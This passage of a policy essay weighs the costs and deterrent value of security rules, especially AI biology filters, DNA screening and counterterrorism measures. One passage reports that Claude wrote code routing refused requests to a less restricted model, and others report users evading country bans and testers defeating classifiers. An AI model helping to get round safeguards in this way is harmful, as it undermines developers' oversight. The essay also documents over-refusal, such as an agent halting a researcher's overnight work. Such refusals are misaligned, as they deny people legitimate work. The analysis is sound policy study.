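The largest known loss to users came with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A blocked question goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none. In August the company narrowed the filter and reported about 85% fewer of these diversions in its own testing. It didn't say how many there were before, so outsiders can't work out how many remain. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

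Even so, the broad filter may have restricted users less than the alternative. Anthropic says it would otherwise have held the model back from all its users for weeks or months. By that comparison, biologists lost very little to the filter, because they would have had no Fable 5 either way. Once a narrower filter is ready, that comparison no longer applies, and users lose everything the narrower filter would have allowed for as long as the broad one stays.

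Biologists' accounts show effects of refusals that the percentages miss, though they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher describes leaving the company's coding agent to work overnight before a deadline and finding that it had stopped with a warning about biological research. The researcher had reported a similar problem a year earlier. That night would count as only one or two refusals in a refusal rate. *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), a summary of an essay by an anonymous biologist, puts the burden of proof on Anthropic because all technology can be used for good or bad ends.

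A company can also cut a user off. Anthropic blocked several people in 2026 after activity that looked like bioweapons research, without knowing whether they meant any harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. If any of them were doing honest work, they lost far more than the answer to one question, and a refusal rate does not measure that loss.

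### What vetting asks of researchers

Developers mainly answer these complaints by giving approved users a less restricted service. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". It offers an alternative to select institutions that have service agreements with it, after reviewing things such as their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limits customers to research that their institution has authorised and their approved application describes, and asks them to sign formal assurances. A laboratory whose project changes direction would presumably need new approval. Anthropic runs a similar Life Sciences Verification Program.

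For a large university this is mostly a set-up cost, because lawyers and safety officers deal with the application only once. A student, a small company or a scientist in a country with few such institutions may never get through the application. Carter and Butchello, who propose managed access for specialised biological tools, make fair access one of their two central principles and want funders to give developers who follow it free or cheap computing. They also point out that developers can ask less of people who use a tool through a hosted service than of people who download it in full.

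Vetting shows a weakness in the idea of sunk cost. The cost of getting approved is sunk only for people who have already paid it. New researchers and new companies pay it every year, so it belongs in the marginal cost of the rule, and a review that surveys only approved users will miss it. (Those who have paid also acquire a reason to lobby for the rule, because it now burdens their rivals more than themselves.)

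### DNA orders and pathogen data

Suppliers who screen DNA orders pay for software, for staff to investigate doubtful orders, and for the time it takes to establish who a customer is. The software is largely a set-up cost, but staff are an ongoing expense. There is only indirect evidence of the total cost. Firms that screen are at a competitive disadvantage, which suggests that the cost matters to them but doesn't show how large it is. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that disadvantage, but society would still pay for the screening.

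The new American requirement to check orders as short as 50 nucleotides probably raises the cost of checking per dollar of sales, because staff take about as long to resolve a false alarm on a short, cheap order as on a long one.

The burdens of restricting pathogen data are still predictions, because the five tiers of Bloomfield and colleagues are only a proposal. They expect institutions to resist keeping detailed logs of who used which data because of the paperwork. Protected computing needs special hardware that most academic researchers do not have. Automatic risk scores could block legitimate work if they raise too many false alarms, and recognising users by how they type would need months of tracking for each person. The proposal would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, which would remove what might otherwise be the largest burden. Its common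 standards could also make the data more useful for training legitimate models, and developers could worry less about releasing some models openly.

### Who pays, and who keeps count

The people who decide whether to keep a restriction usually bear only part of its burden. Anthropic pays for the computing that its classifiers use, but researchers lose hours of work. Patients who would have benefited from the research lose out too, and most will never know it. Companies still have a reason to consider their users, because blocked customers can move to a competitor, and Anthropic cut wrongful refusals along with its computing bill. A legal duty that binds every developer removes that pressure, because customers have nowhere else to go.

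A log of refusals also leaves out the questions biologists have stopped asking and the projects students have avoided. The refusal rate can even fall as the damage grows, because biologists give up on the service. A better measure would compare what similar researchers start and finish with and without the restriction, for example before and after they gain approved access.

Ten rules that each take 1% of a researcher's time together take nearly 10%, though each could pass its own review. Reviewing rules separately can also go wrong when they overlap. Suppose that at a yearly chance of 0.2%, two similar filters cost $50 million a year each. Either one alone removes 10% of the risk, worth $100 million, but both together remove only 12%, worth $120 million. A reviewer who assesses each filter on its own will keep both, for a net gain of $20 million. Two reviewers who each assume that the other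 filter will stay will drop both and gain nothing. Reviewers need to assess the filters together to find the best choice, which is to keep one for a net gain of $50 million.

Finally, the published figures come from a company with an interest in them. When Sharma and colleagues presented the first classifiers in 2025, they wrote that a 23.7% overhead and 0.38% more refusals "maintain deployment viability". A year later, when Cunningham and colleagues presented the replacement, they wrote that the same overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the old system. Both teams worked at Anthropic and shared some members. The measurements may well be sound, but the judgement of whether the burden was acceptable changed when the company had a new system to present, which is one reason to want an independent audit of the overhead and refusals.

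### Cheap layers as a defence

Defenders of these restrictions can reply that a good defence consists of imperfect measures that each impose little burden, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Sharma and colleagues compare such measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack stops most things because the holes seldom line up. On this view, removing each layer because it does little by itself would eventually leave no defence.

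Their own tests support this up to a point. In a sample of outside testers' attempts to get harmful answers from a prototype, about 14% succeeded when the model had only its ordinary training. Adding a classifier for users' messages cut that to 2%, and adding another for the model's answers cut it to 0.5%. The second classifier therefore stopped three quarters of the attempts that got past the first. It should also cost less to run, because in ordinary Claude.ai traffic the answers are about 600 units of text long, against 19,000 for the messages.

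The calculation also shows how much each layer is worth. Suppose five independent layers each stop 30% of the attacks that reach them. Together they stop about 83%, compared with 76% for four, so the fifth removes about 7% of the original risk. If the yearly chance of a successful attack would be 0.2% without any layers and the loss $500 billion, the fifth layer is worth $72 million a year. It is worth keeping if it costs $50 million a year, but not if it also causes research delays costing $60 million a year. The layer is worth less if the same attackers tend to get past all five, because the later layers then stop few of the attackers the earlier ones missed.

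## Keeping a rule because it may be deterring attacks

To value a layer of defence, analysts need to know how often people would attack without it. While the layer is in place, they can count only the attacks and attempts that still happen, and a low count may mean the layer is working.

Deterrence is hard to measure because it consists of attacks that people never attempt once a rule has made them look too hard or too risky. Analysts can count the guns that airport guards find in bags, but they have no record of would-be attackers who hear about the guards and stay home. Supporters of almost any rule can therefore say that it is deterring attackers, and critics can fairly ask how they know.

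### The umbrella argument

The clearest statement of the argument comes from a case about voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a record of racial discrimination, mostly in the American South, to get federal approval before changing election rules, a process known as preclearance. Shelby County, Alabama, challenged the requirement, arguing that the formula for choosing the places was decades old and that Black and white voters in those places had long registered and voted at about equal rates. In 2013 the Supreme Court agreed, five to four, and struck down the formula, which effectively ended preclearance.

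Justice Ginsburg (2013), in *Shelby County v. Holder*, wrote for the four dissenters that dropping a safeguard while it was still stopping discriminatory changes was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She also argued that a legislature has trouble justifying renewal of such a law whether or not it has worked. If the law has worked, there is less discrimination to point to and opponents call it unnecessary, while if it has failed, there is plenty of discrimination but little reason to renew it.

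Ginsburg had some evidence of the threat, because the Department of Justice documented its refusals of voting changes that state and local governments kept proposing. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports that the department objected to about 2,300 of the 400,000 proposals it reviewed between 1982 and 2005. But it issued only 76 objections between 2000 and 2012. Fewer officials may have wanted to discriminate, or they may have stopped proposing changes they expected the department to refuse.

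The end of preclearance made it possible to find out more. Texas announced within a day of the ruling that it would enforce a voter-identification law that federal review had suspended. North Carolina soon passed a broad set of restrictions, which a federal court struck down three years later. Komisarchik and White then compared the formerly supervised counties with the rest of the country before and after 2013, so that national trends would not distort the result. Identification laws had clearly changed, and the evidence on decisions by county officials was mixed. The gaps in registration and turnout between white voters and Black or Hispanic voters did not significantly widen up to 2020. (Other researchers, who compared turnout block by block, did find that minority voters' relative turnout fell.)

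Ginsburg was therefore right that the rule was still holding some officials back. But Komisarchik and White's evidence suggests that what those officials did after it ended harmed participation much less than the rule's defenders had feared, at least in the first seven years. An argument from deterrence needs evidence of both how much a rule deters and how much harm the deterred acts would do, since a rule can hold back many acts that would each have done little harm.

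### What a quiet record can show

There is usually much less evidence about security rules than about preclearance. Suppose a rule has been in force for ten years and nobody has attempted the attack it guards against. The deterrence hypothesis is that the rule cuts attempts from 0.3 a year, or about three a decade, to 0.03 a year. The no-effect hypothesis is that few people want to carry out such an attack, so there would be 0.03 attempts a year with or without the rule.

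If attempts arrive independently at a steady average rate, the probability of seeing none is

P(no attempts in t years) = e^(−rate × t)

With the rule in place, the rate of attempts is 0.03 a year under both hypotheses, so the probability of ten quiet years is e^(−0.3), or 74%, under both. The quiet decade therefore doesn't favor either hypothesis. An attempt during that decade wouldn't have either, because it was equally likely under both. The hypotheses differ only in the rate of attempts expected after the rule is removed.

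| What happens | Probability if the rule deters | Probability if it has no effect | What it does to the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiet years under the rule | 74% | 74% | Nothing |
| Three quiet years after repeal | 41% | 91% | 2.2 to 1 against deterrence |
| At least one attempt in three years after repeal | 59% | 9% | 6.9 to 1 for deterrence |

Three quiet years after repeal are weak evidence that the rule was not deterring attacks. An official who initially thought deterrence as likely as not should still give it a 31% chance. It would take about eight and a half quiet years to shift the odds against deterrence by a factor of ten. An attempt would be much more informative, but it is the event the rule was meant to prevent. If the rule does deter attacks, the expected number of attempts over a three-year trial without it is 0.9, compared with 0.09 if it stays in place.

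A quiet decade does count against a third possibility, that the threat is high and the rule useless. If there were 0.3 attempts a year with or without the rule, the probability of ten quiet years would be only 5%. So the record supports the claim that the danger is small while the rule is in force. An analyst who concludes from this record that the danger would also be small without the rule has assumed that the rule does nothing.

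A small chance of deterrence can justify a rule. In the running example, a successful attack costs $500 billion and the rule costs $50 million a year. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, preventing 0.27 attempts a year is worth $1.35 billion a year. Officials should keep the rule if they think there is more than about a 4% chance that it deters that many attempts. Three quiet years after repeal would not bring most officials' estimates below 4%.

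This shows how much depends on the figure of 0.3 attempts a year, which a supporter of the rule could have made up. The figure can be checked against how effective supporters say the rule is. If 0.03 attempts a year still happen and supporters say the rule stops half of all attempts, there would be 0.06 a year without it. If they say it stops 90%, there would be 0.3, and if they say 99%, there would be three. At three a year, people should have been making attempts regularly before the rule existed, and should still be making them wherever it does not apply. The more effective supporters say a rule is, the easier it should be for them to find those attempts.

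### Metal detectors and hidden trackers

Researchers have sometimes been able to test whether a security rule deters attacks. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, after a wave of hijackings, and the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterwards. Two other economists, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, suspected that the fall in hijackings was only part of the effect. They expected terrorist groups to behave like firms, which switch to a substitute when one input becomes more expensive, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

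Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of each type of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They modeled each count as depending on recent counts of every type, and tested whether the counts shifted when a government introduced a policy. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, which included two laws and a raid on Libya, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

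Displacement occurs when a rule leads an attacker to switch to another target, method or supplier. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, tried to measure it by pooling five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other terrorist events rose by about 6.8, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates crime-prevention programmes. The net change was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The five studies are not fully independent, because four used data from the same two decades, and none covers the measures that airports introduced after 2001. There is even less evidence on other measures. Lum and her co-authors searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found seven that contained even moderately rigorous evaluations.

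Criminologists have long doubted that blocking one kind of attack automatically displaces attackers to another. Hsu and Apel (2015) re-examined the metal detectors in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* and pointed out that crime prevention often also reduces crime against targets it was not protecting. In their view, whether attackers switch depends on details such as the skills and equipment the alternative attack requires.

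Counting events also treats every attack as equally bad, but the keep-or-drop rule depends on the size of the loss. If a group gives up on a biological attack that would have caused $500 billion in losses and sets off a car bomb instead, the switch cancels only 0.02% of the security rule's benefit, using the loss of about $100 million per attack that Mueller and Stewart's figures imply. Displacement weakens the case for a rule much more when the attacker carries out the same attack by another route.

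Car theft offers a cleaner measurement of deterrence. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can find it after a theft. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so thieves can't avoid the protected cars, and stealing any car in the city becomes riskier. Lojack reached different cities at different times, and Ayres and Levitt compared theft rates as it spread. When the share of cars with a transmitter rose by one percentage point, thefts fell by about 20% in large cities and by about 5% in the rest of the state. Other crimes hardly changed, which suggests that thieves did not switch to them. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an extra transmitter in a high-crime area brought society about 15 times what it cost, and that the car's owner received less than a tenth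 of the benefit.

These studies were possible because hijackings and car thefts were common enough for a change in their rate to show. The measures also began on a known date or reached some places before others. Police forces and researchers counted the crimes whether or not the measure was in force, along with the crimes to which offenders might have switched. Large biological attacks are too rare for this kind of study, since a quarterly count over 20 years would probably consist entirely of zeros. Researchers would have to count earlier, more common events, such as requests for help, suspicious orders or attempts to get round a restriction.

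### What an AI developer can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains counts of roughly that kind. Among cases from many fields, it describes five in which scientists used Claude models for biology that could also support weapons development. In all five, the scientists had evaded Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and locations, and it does not claim that any of them meant harm.

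In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to an online platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. In another case, a researcher planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers kept that work off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given mostly clerical help.

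The classifiers hardly intervened in the other three cases. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two researchers used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins. This work was outside the classifiers' scope because Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot distinguish good intent from bad in such research, and that it needs information about who its users are.

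These cases show that detection depends on where a developer looks. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without the search, these would have gone uncounted. A rise in known cases from one year to the next could therefore mean more misuse or a more thorough search. Anthropic also cannot search conversations it does not keep, and the platform in the chikungunya case sent its traffic through a service that stores none.

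The report is therefore a poor guide to how many people would try to make a weapon if the restrictions ended. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get round its controls, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat. The people it caught are also unusual in having salaries, laboratories and the backing of a state, and a ban from an American company carries little risk for them. The platform's operator was back within days of losing its accounts. A lone amateur who feared the police might have given up or never begun.

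### Moving to a model without safeguards

The clearest example of displacement from an AI-bio restriction comes from the same platform. Its developers built a mechanism that sent sensitive requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Later they stopped sending such requests to Claude at all and wrote an automatic test that failed if one reached it. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

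How much this matters depends on how many people switch and how good the alternative is. If a rule would remove a share r of the risk when nobody could switch, then with switching it removes

r × (1 − s × u)

where s is the share of blocked attackers who turn to another model, and u is how much that model helps them, as a fraction of the help they lost. In the running example, r is 10% and the rule breaks even at a yearly attack chance of 0.1%. Suppose that 80% of blocked attackers switch. If the alternative is half as useful, the rule removes 6% of the risk and the break-even probability rises to about 0.17%. If the alternative is equally good, the rule removes only 2%, and it breaks even at 0.5%.

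A developer's restriction can therefore lose value when a rival releases a better model without a filter, even if the developer's own model, its filter and the number of would-be attackers stay the same. Anthropic reports that since February 2026 it has disrupted further covert campaigns by seven laboratories in China to train their models on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied exchanges contained little about the subject, and the safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants governments to act against the practice, so independent confirmation would be useful. If the finding holds, u will tend to rise over time.

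Defenders of the restriction can also cite displacement as evidence that it has an effect. The bird-flu researcher continued the work but with weaker help, and the platform's developers built a way around the filter because it was hindering their customers. A rule covering every capable model would make switching harder, but it would also cost more to enforce and leave no unrestricted models to compare against.

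### People who never tried

Refusals and detours reveal nothing about people who never opened an account because they had read that AI companies block and report dangerous requests. There may be many of them or none. A respectable argument for the no-effect hypothesis is that hardly anyone wants to carry out a biological attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history is the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the publication that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use them.

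That record is good evidence about people who already have the skills, but AI-bio restrictions are mainly meant to stop people who lack them. Such people may want to attack but have never been able to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI would give many malicious people of ordinary ability the skills they lack. The history of trained biologists doesn't show whether he is right.

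There is a little evidence about violent groups. University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used AI tools from five developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, for purposes that included designing explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*. These uses broke the developers' rules, so a written prohibition did not deter the group from asking. But the finding concerns conventional weapons, which are far easier to make than biological ones, and it does not show whether anyone in the group considered biological weapons and decided against them.

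Direct experiments cannot supply the missing evidence. Steph Guerra of RAND told the newspaper that nobody can test whether AI helps someone to build a bioweapon by having someone build one. An experiment on deterrence would be worse, because it would need people who wanted to use the weapon.

### Whether anyone could prove the claim wrong

Critics say the deterrence argument is unfalsifiable because its supporters count the absence of attacks as proof that the rule works and an attack as proof that the country needs more of it. That complaint is fair against supporters who reason this way, but the claim itself can be tested when the rule differs between places, times or groups. For example, hidden car trackers came to some cities before others, and federal preclearance of voting changes ended on a single day after half a century.

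AI-bio restrictions differ in all these respects. Some developers filter biology requests strictly and others barely do. Anthropic introduced stricter classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and narrowed the ones on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. Not all DNA suppliers have screened orders. A government or company could also create differences on purpose by lifting a rule in stages.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the requests that developers receive. If a filter only blocks people, dangerous requests should keep arriving at about the same rate after it starts. If it deters people, the requests should dwindle as word spreads, without a matching rise on services that have no filter. If it displaces them, requests to other services should rise by about as much as they fall on the filtered one. If hardly anyone wants to attack, such requests should be rare even on the most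 permissive service.

Each comparison has flaws. Honest biologists also give up on a service that blocks them, so investigators would have to separate their requests from the dangerous ones, which Anthropic found very hard. A permissive service may receive more dangerous requests only because it attracts attackers whom other services turned away. Ayres and Levitt could rule out a simple shift of thefts from one place to another because thefts also fell in the rest of the state. A similar check here would need logs from several competing developers, and models that people run on their own computers produce no logs for anyone to collect.

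Even so, the comparisons would put some limits on what supporters can claim. Someone who says that filters stop 90% of attempts should expect to find roughly ten times as many attempts per user where there are no filters, or explain why they would not show up there. A developer with a permissive model could search its old conversations, and a DNA supplier that never screened could run its past orders through the software that other suppliers use. If such searches found almost nothing, the figure of 0.3 attempts a year would be hard to defend. Supporters who refuse to say where a difference should appear have no better evidence for their rule than the lack of recorded incidents, which would look the same if the rule did nothing.

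## The case that rules survive through inertia and capture

Sceptics think few governments keep an old security rule because someone has weighed the doubts, the yearly cost and the attacks it might be preventing. In their view, rules survive through inertia, because nobody has put their repeal on an agenda, or through capture, because an industry that gains from a rule has worked to keep it. A compulsory review might end a neglected rule, but an industry that had captured the reviewers would get its rule renewed.

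### Rules that nobody revisits

Counting old rules is a poor way to measure inertia, since a rule may last for decades because people still want it. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by studying more than 800 state policies that Americans have decided since 1900 in close referendums, which could have gone either way. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reproduces the abstract of his paper.

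Freitas-Groff used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote becomes law and one that wins 49.5% does not, although the two are about equally popular. He compared measures that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the cut-off. Narrow winners and narrow losers should be alike in subject, quality and public support, so any later difference in whether the policy is in force should come from the vote itself.

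Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. That effect would fade if voters and legislators kept returning to each question and deciding it on its merits. He found no sign that people come to like a policy by living with it. Fading attention fits his data best. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then returns to normal. Few people campaign to repeal a law that hardly anyone is thinking about, or to revive a failed proposal. He concludes that many policies are in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what the electorate now wants.

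Security rules are probably prone to the same thing, because governments tend to write them just after an attack or an alarming report. By the time a reassuring assessment arrives, most people have stopped paying attention. A rule's survival is therefore very weak evidence that it is worth having, even for a checkpoint that has been there for 20 years.

Inertia also undermines the case for keeping a rule until a study is complete. In the one-year wait example, keeping the rule was worth $190 million and dropping it at once was worth $140 million, but both figures hold only if officials act on the study's findings. Because of inertia, they might act only half the time and otherwise leave things as they are.

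| | Keep for one year, then decide | Drop now, reinstate if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Officials always act on the study | $190 million | $140 million |
| Officials act on it half the time | $40 million | $70 million |

If the study is reassuring and nobody repeals the rule, keeping it loses $37.5 million a year for ten years, and a reassuring study is four times as likely as an alarming one. Inertia does less harm to the plan of repealing the rule now, though officials may then fail to bring back a rule they need. Keeping the rule until the study is done stops being the better plan once officials ignore the study more than about 31% of the time. An agency that wants to wait for evidence therefore has to show that it has dropped rules on evidence before.

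Freitas-Groff's results come mainly from American state referendums, and there are signs that inertia is weaker elsewhere. He found similar patterns in smaller samples of Congressional legislation and foreign referendums, but failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Legislatures also often repeal obsolete laws, and campaigners do try again after a defeat. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied local votes on preserving land and found that places where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums.

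Most security rules can be loosened gradually, and a company can change its own rules without a vote. Anthropic introduced the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 and narrowed it the same year. Inertia is a poor explanation of AI-bio restrictions while so many people are arguing about them, though it could become a better one once public attention has moved on.

### People who have built their business on a rule

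Economists often say that a rule lasts because the people who gain from it organise to defend it. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) calls this explanation seriously incomplete. Farmers organised enough to keep a subsidy would presumably have been organised enough to win it from scratch, so the explanation doesn't show that the subsidy survives because it already exists. To show that, it would have to explain why having had a policy makes people fight harder for it.

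Their answer is that people spend money to take advantage of a policy and cannot get it back. In their model, a firm chooses between two lines of business, one of which pays well only while the government keeps a certain policy. In an invented example, a software company earns $100 million a year from ordinary laboratory software. If it sold security-screening software instead, it would earn $130 million a year with a screening rule in force and $70 million without one. Each switch between the two businesses costs $10 million. The rule costs everyone else $80 million a year. In the first year the threat is real and the rule gives them protection worth $90 million, but by the second year the threat has gone.

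| In the second year | Company already sells screening software | Company never switched |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay to have the rule | $40 million | $20 million |
| Loss from the rule, to company and public together | $40 million | $60 million |
| Payment that would win over the policymaker | $20 million | $30 million |
| Result | Rule stays | No rule |

The third row assumes a policymaker who will sacrifice two dollars of the country's wealth for one dollar of his own, so he has to receive half of what the country loses. The company will pay that much if it has already switched, since without the rule it would have to spend $10 million to go back to a business that earns $30 million less. It will not pay that much if it never switched, so the rule is in force in the second year only because it was in force in the first.

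In general, if g is the company's yearly gain from the rule and D the joint yearly loss, both before the switching cost s, the past decides the outcome when

(D − s) ÷ (g + s) < γ ≤ (D + s) ÷ (g − s)

where γ is the amount of public wealth the policymaker will give up for a dollar of his own. Here g is 30, D is 50 and s is 10, so the condition holds for any γ above 1 and up to 3. If switching is free, the two sides are equal and history makes no difference. Coate and Morris therefore predict that rules last longer where people have sunk more money into them.

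This complicates the argument that a rule is worth keeping once someone has paid to set it up. The company's investment cuts the rule's joint loss from $60 million to $40 million a year, but it also gives the company a reason to pay to keep a rule that is still wasteful.

Policymakers can also reject a good rule because they expect it to outlive its purpose. In the example, the country gains $20 million if the rule is repealed after one year, even after the company has paid to switch twice, but loses $20 million if the rule lasts two years. A policymaker who foresees that the rule will stay should refuse it, and Coate and Morris call this a political failure. Supporters of emergency security rules therefore have as much reason as opponents to want a believable way of ending them.

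Coate and Morris acknowledge that their model depends on a strong assumption, that only the firm can lobby. If the public were organised too, it would outbid the firm and end the wasteful rule. Their paper also doesn't test the theory, and Freitas-Groff's finding that policies do not seem to build their own support over time counts somewhat against it. However, that finding comes from referendums, which put questions to whole electorates, and the mechanism should be strongest for narrow rules with a few specialised suppliers.

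### What counts as capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. On this definition, a firm that pays to keep a harmful rule has captured it. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. An industry may benefit from a rule without having made any such effort.

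Carpenter and Moss think scholars and journalists have been far too quick to conclude that regulators were captured. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that set up the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would grow friendlier to the railroads with age. The letter proves only that one man with a stake in the matter expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Still, it clearly describes why the targets of a rule might want to keep it if they fear a stricter replacement.

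Another example concerns limits on cotton dust in American factories. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied. He inferred that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule's stability could equally be explained by inertia, public support, or American institutions that make any change difficult.

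They also distinguish capture by its severity. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, while weak capture reduces a rule's value without wiping it out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, write the condition for strong capture as

B − K − C < η

where B is the rule's benefit, K its cost, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that justifies having a rule (zero in the simplest case). B and K correspond to r × p × L and c in the keep-or-drop rule. Suppose an industry has persuaded the government to accept only its own certified equipment, which adds $20 million a year to the cost of the running example.

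| Yearly chance of attack without the rule | B | K | C | Net benefit | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $100 million | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | Weak |
| 0.12% | $60 million | $50 million | $20 million | −$10 million | Strong |
| 0.05% | $25 million | $50 million | $20 million | −$45 million | Strong |

A falling threat can turn weak capture into strong capture even if the industry does nothing new. In the middle row, the rule would still be worth $10 million a year without the equipment requirement, so officials should try to remove the requirement first and repeal the rule only if they cannot. In the last row, the rule is not worth having even without the requirement. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and they object to the habit of treating any sign of industry influence as a reason to deregulate.

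Industries also gain by getting rid of rules. Earlier scholars worried about firms that wanted regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule weakened, left unenforced or abolished against the public interest. One plausible case they mention is a set of rulings by two federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s that exempted national banks and federal thrifts from state mortgage laws. They believe pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to extend it.

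When a threat assessment falls, a company that wants to drop a safeguard because it annoys customers can cite the same reassuring study as a disinterested official. Repeal may then be the right decision or a result of capture, so whether a rule survives does not show whether the public interest prevailed.

### Counterterrorism after 2001

American homeland security is the sceptics' best-documented case. In 2002, intelligence reports estimated that there were between 2,000 and 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. In 2005, the FBI and other agencies said in a secret report that they had not been able to find a single true sleeper cell. Mueller (2010), in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, argues that many policies date from the time of the larger estimates, and that those estimates may still be distorting policy.

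Spending did not fall when the threat estimate did. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put the increase over the decade after the attacks at more than $1 trillion. About $690 billion of it was direct spending by governments and companies, and the rest was costs such as airport delays. Their break-even analysis requires 1,667 Times Square-sized attacks a year, which is equivalent to 167 attacks a year costing $1 billion each, or one attack every three years costing $500 billion, the loss in the running example.

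Much of Mueller and Stewart's evidence concerns how the Department of Homeland Security made its decisions. To choose which sites to protect, the department often added a score out of 80 for a site's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to a score out of 20 for the likelihood of one. A site that nobody would ever attack could therefore rank above one that terrorists were certain to hit. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every US-bound shipping container, the department agreed that the study would be useful but said it "would place significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart think a few analysts could have done it in a year at most. This is a clear case of inertia, because the department declined to find out whether a very costly rule was worth keeping.

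Other cases look more like special-interest pressure. Almost anything can be a terrorist target, so almost any place can ask for money for protection. Mueller quotes a senator from Vermont complaining that the Bush administration wanted to shortchange rural states, and a senator from New York complaining that the administration had no constituency in big cities. Officials who expect blame for the next attack and firms that sell screening, guarding and other compliance services also have reasons to keep a rule in place.

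Public opinion may matter more than any of them. A later paper from the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the two researchers' 2014 analysis, reports that 58% of Americans worried just after the 2001 attacks that they or a relative might become a victim of terrorism. The share fell to around 40% by the end of that year and stayed there for a decade and a half, although an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack in that period was something like one in 50 million a year. The paper argues that officials were mostly following this fear, not creating it. If so, many rules lasted because voters wanted them, which is neither inertia nor capture. But the paper also finds that the spending did not make people feel safer, so its defenders cannot easily count reassurance among its benefits. (They can say that people might have been more frightened without it, and polls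 cannot settle that.)

The break-even figures already allow for much of the possibility that few people died because the measures worked, since Mueller and Stewart assumed that old and new measures together removed 95% of the risk. By their count, Islamist extremists killed 19 people in the United States between the 2001 attacks and 2014, or about 1.5 a year. If the measures stopped 95% of such deaths, there would have been about 30 a year without them. To justify about $100 billion a year on lives saved alone, even at $14 million a life, the measures had to prevent 6,000 to 7,000 deaths a year, or more than 99.9% of those that would otherwise have occurred. An analyst who believes they did should be able to point to thousands of failed attempts.

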